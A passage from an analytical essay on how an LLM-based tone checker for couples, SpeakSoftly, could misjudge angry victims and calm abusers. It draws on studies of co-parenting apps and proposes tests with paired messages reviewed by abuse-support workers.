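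SpeakSoftly's detector doesn't take a backstory, so the risk of an abuser writing one is an inference about future versions, which might ask users to describe their relationship. Negative backstories made Llama and Gemini rate a speaker's words more harshly than people did, so a man who described his girlfriend as a liar might get more of her messages flagged. He could also manipulate the guidance feature without writing a backstory. If he insulted her on the phone and then returned to the chat, the last 20 messages would show her anger but not his insults.

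Partners have cited chatbots' verdicts against each other, but no source here documents anyone using a tone checker's score this way. Privacy settings make that harder, but someone could still paste a partner's message into their own draft, wait for the red bars and take a screenshot.

There is better evidence that some parents manipulate the written record. Five of the nine mothers in Irving's smaller group said the other parent used the app to create a false record. Irving and Boxall interviewed 18 separated mothers for *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance* (2026) and found that record-keeping could help abusers keep control but could also help mothers resist it. If each message had a tone score, an abuser who writes politely would have another seemingly objective record to show a judge.

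### Angry victims and calm abusers

SpeakSoftly's definition of destructive speech could also work against victims. Consider two invented messages:

| Message | Likely rating under the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop tracking my phone. You're controlling." | destructive | a command, a label and an accusation |
| "I just worry when I can't see where you are, sweetheart." | normal | affection and the speaker's own feelings |

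These ratings are inferred from the wording of the prompt, and Gemini might do better. But a model that followed the instructions closely would interrupt the person who objects to surveillance and let the request for surveillance through. Adding a check for manipulation to the prompt wouldn't reliably fix this, because models that look for manipulation miss some of it and flag many messages that contain none.

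Calm messages can hurt. One mother in Irving's study received a friendly Mother's Day message praising her as a mother from her ex-partner, whom she described as her rapist. She believed he had sent it to upset her and ruin her lunch with her daughter. She wrote that the message would "play" well in court and that she would look crazy for objecting to it. No tone checker could detect the harm from these words alone, and even one given the history would need a way to choose between conflicting accounts of it.

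Other parents disguised attempts to monitor the mother's whereabouts as questions about the child. Language filters can also miss open abuse. One man put his insults into screenshots, and his app's filter didn't catch them.

The guidance feature may be riskier for victims of abuse than the detector, because it encourages users to keep looking for the needs behind their partner's emotions. This could help two people arguing about the dishes, but a woman whose boyfriend demands to see her location might conclude that he needs reassurance and that she should provide it. The prompt contains no exception for threats, surveillance or fear. Chan and colleagues recruited couples who often had aggressive arguments by text and excluded topics that seemed too threatening to the relationship, but they don't describe screening for coercive control.

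Designers could test for this before they release such a tool. They could write pairs of messages like the two in the table, have people who work with victims of abuse check them, and measure how often the detector flags the objection and misses the controlling message. The guidance feature needs a similar test, which it would pass if it recognized the danger and stopped trying to improve the victim's tone.
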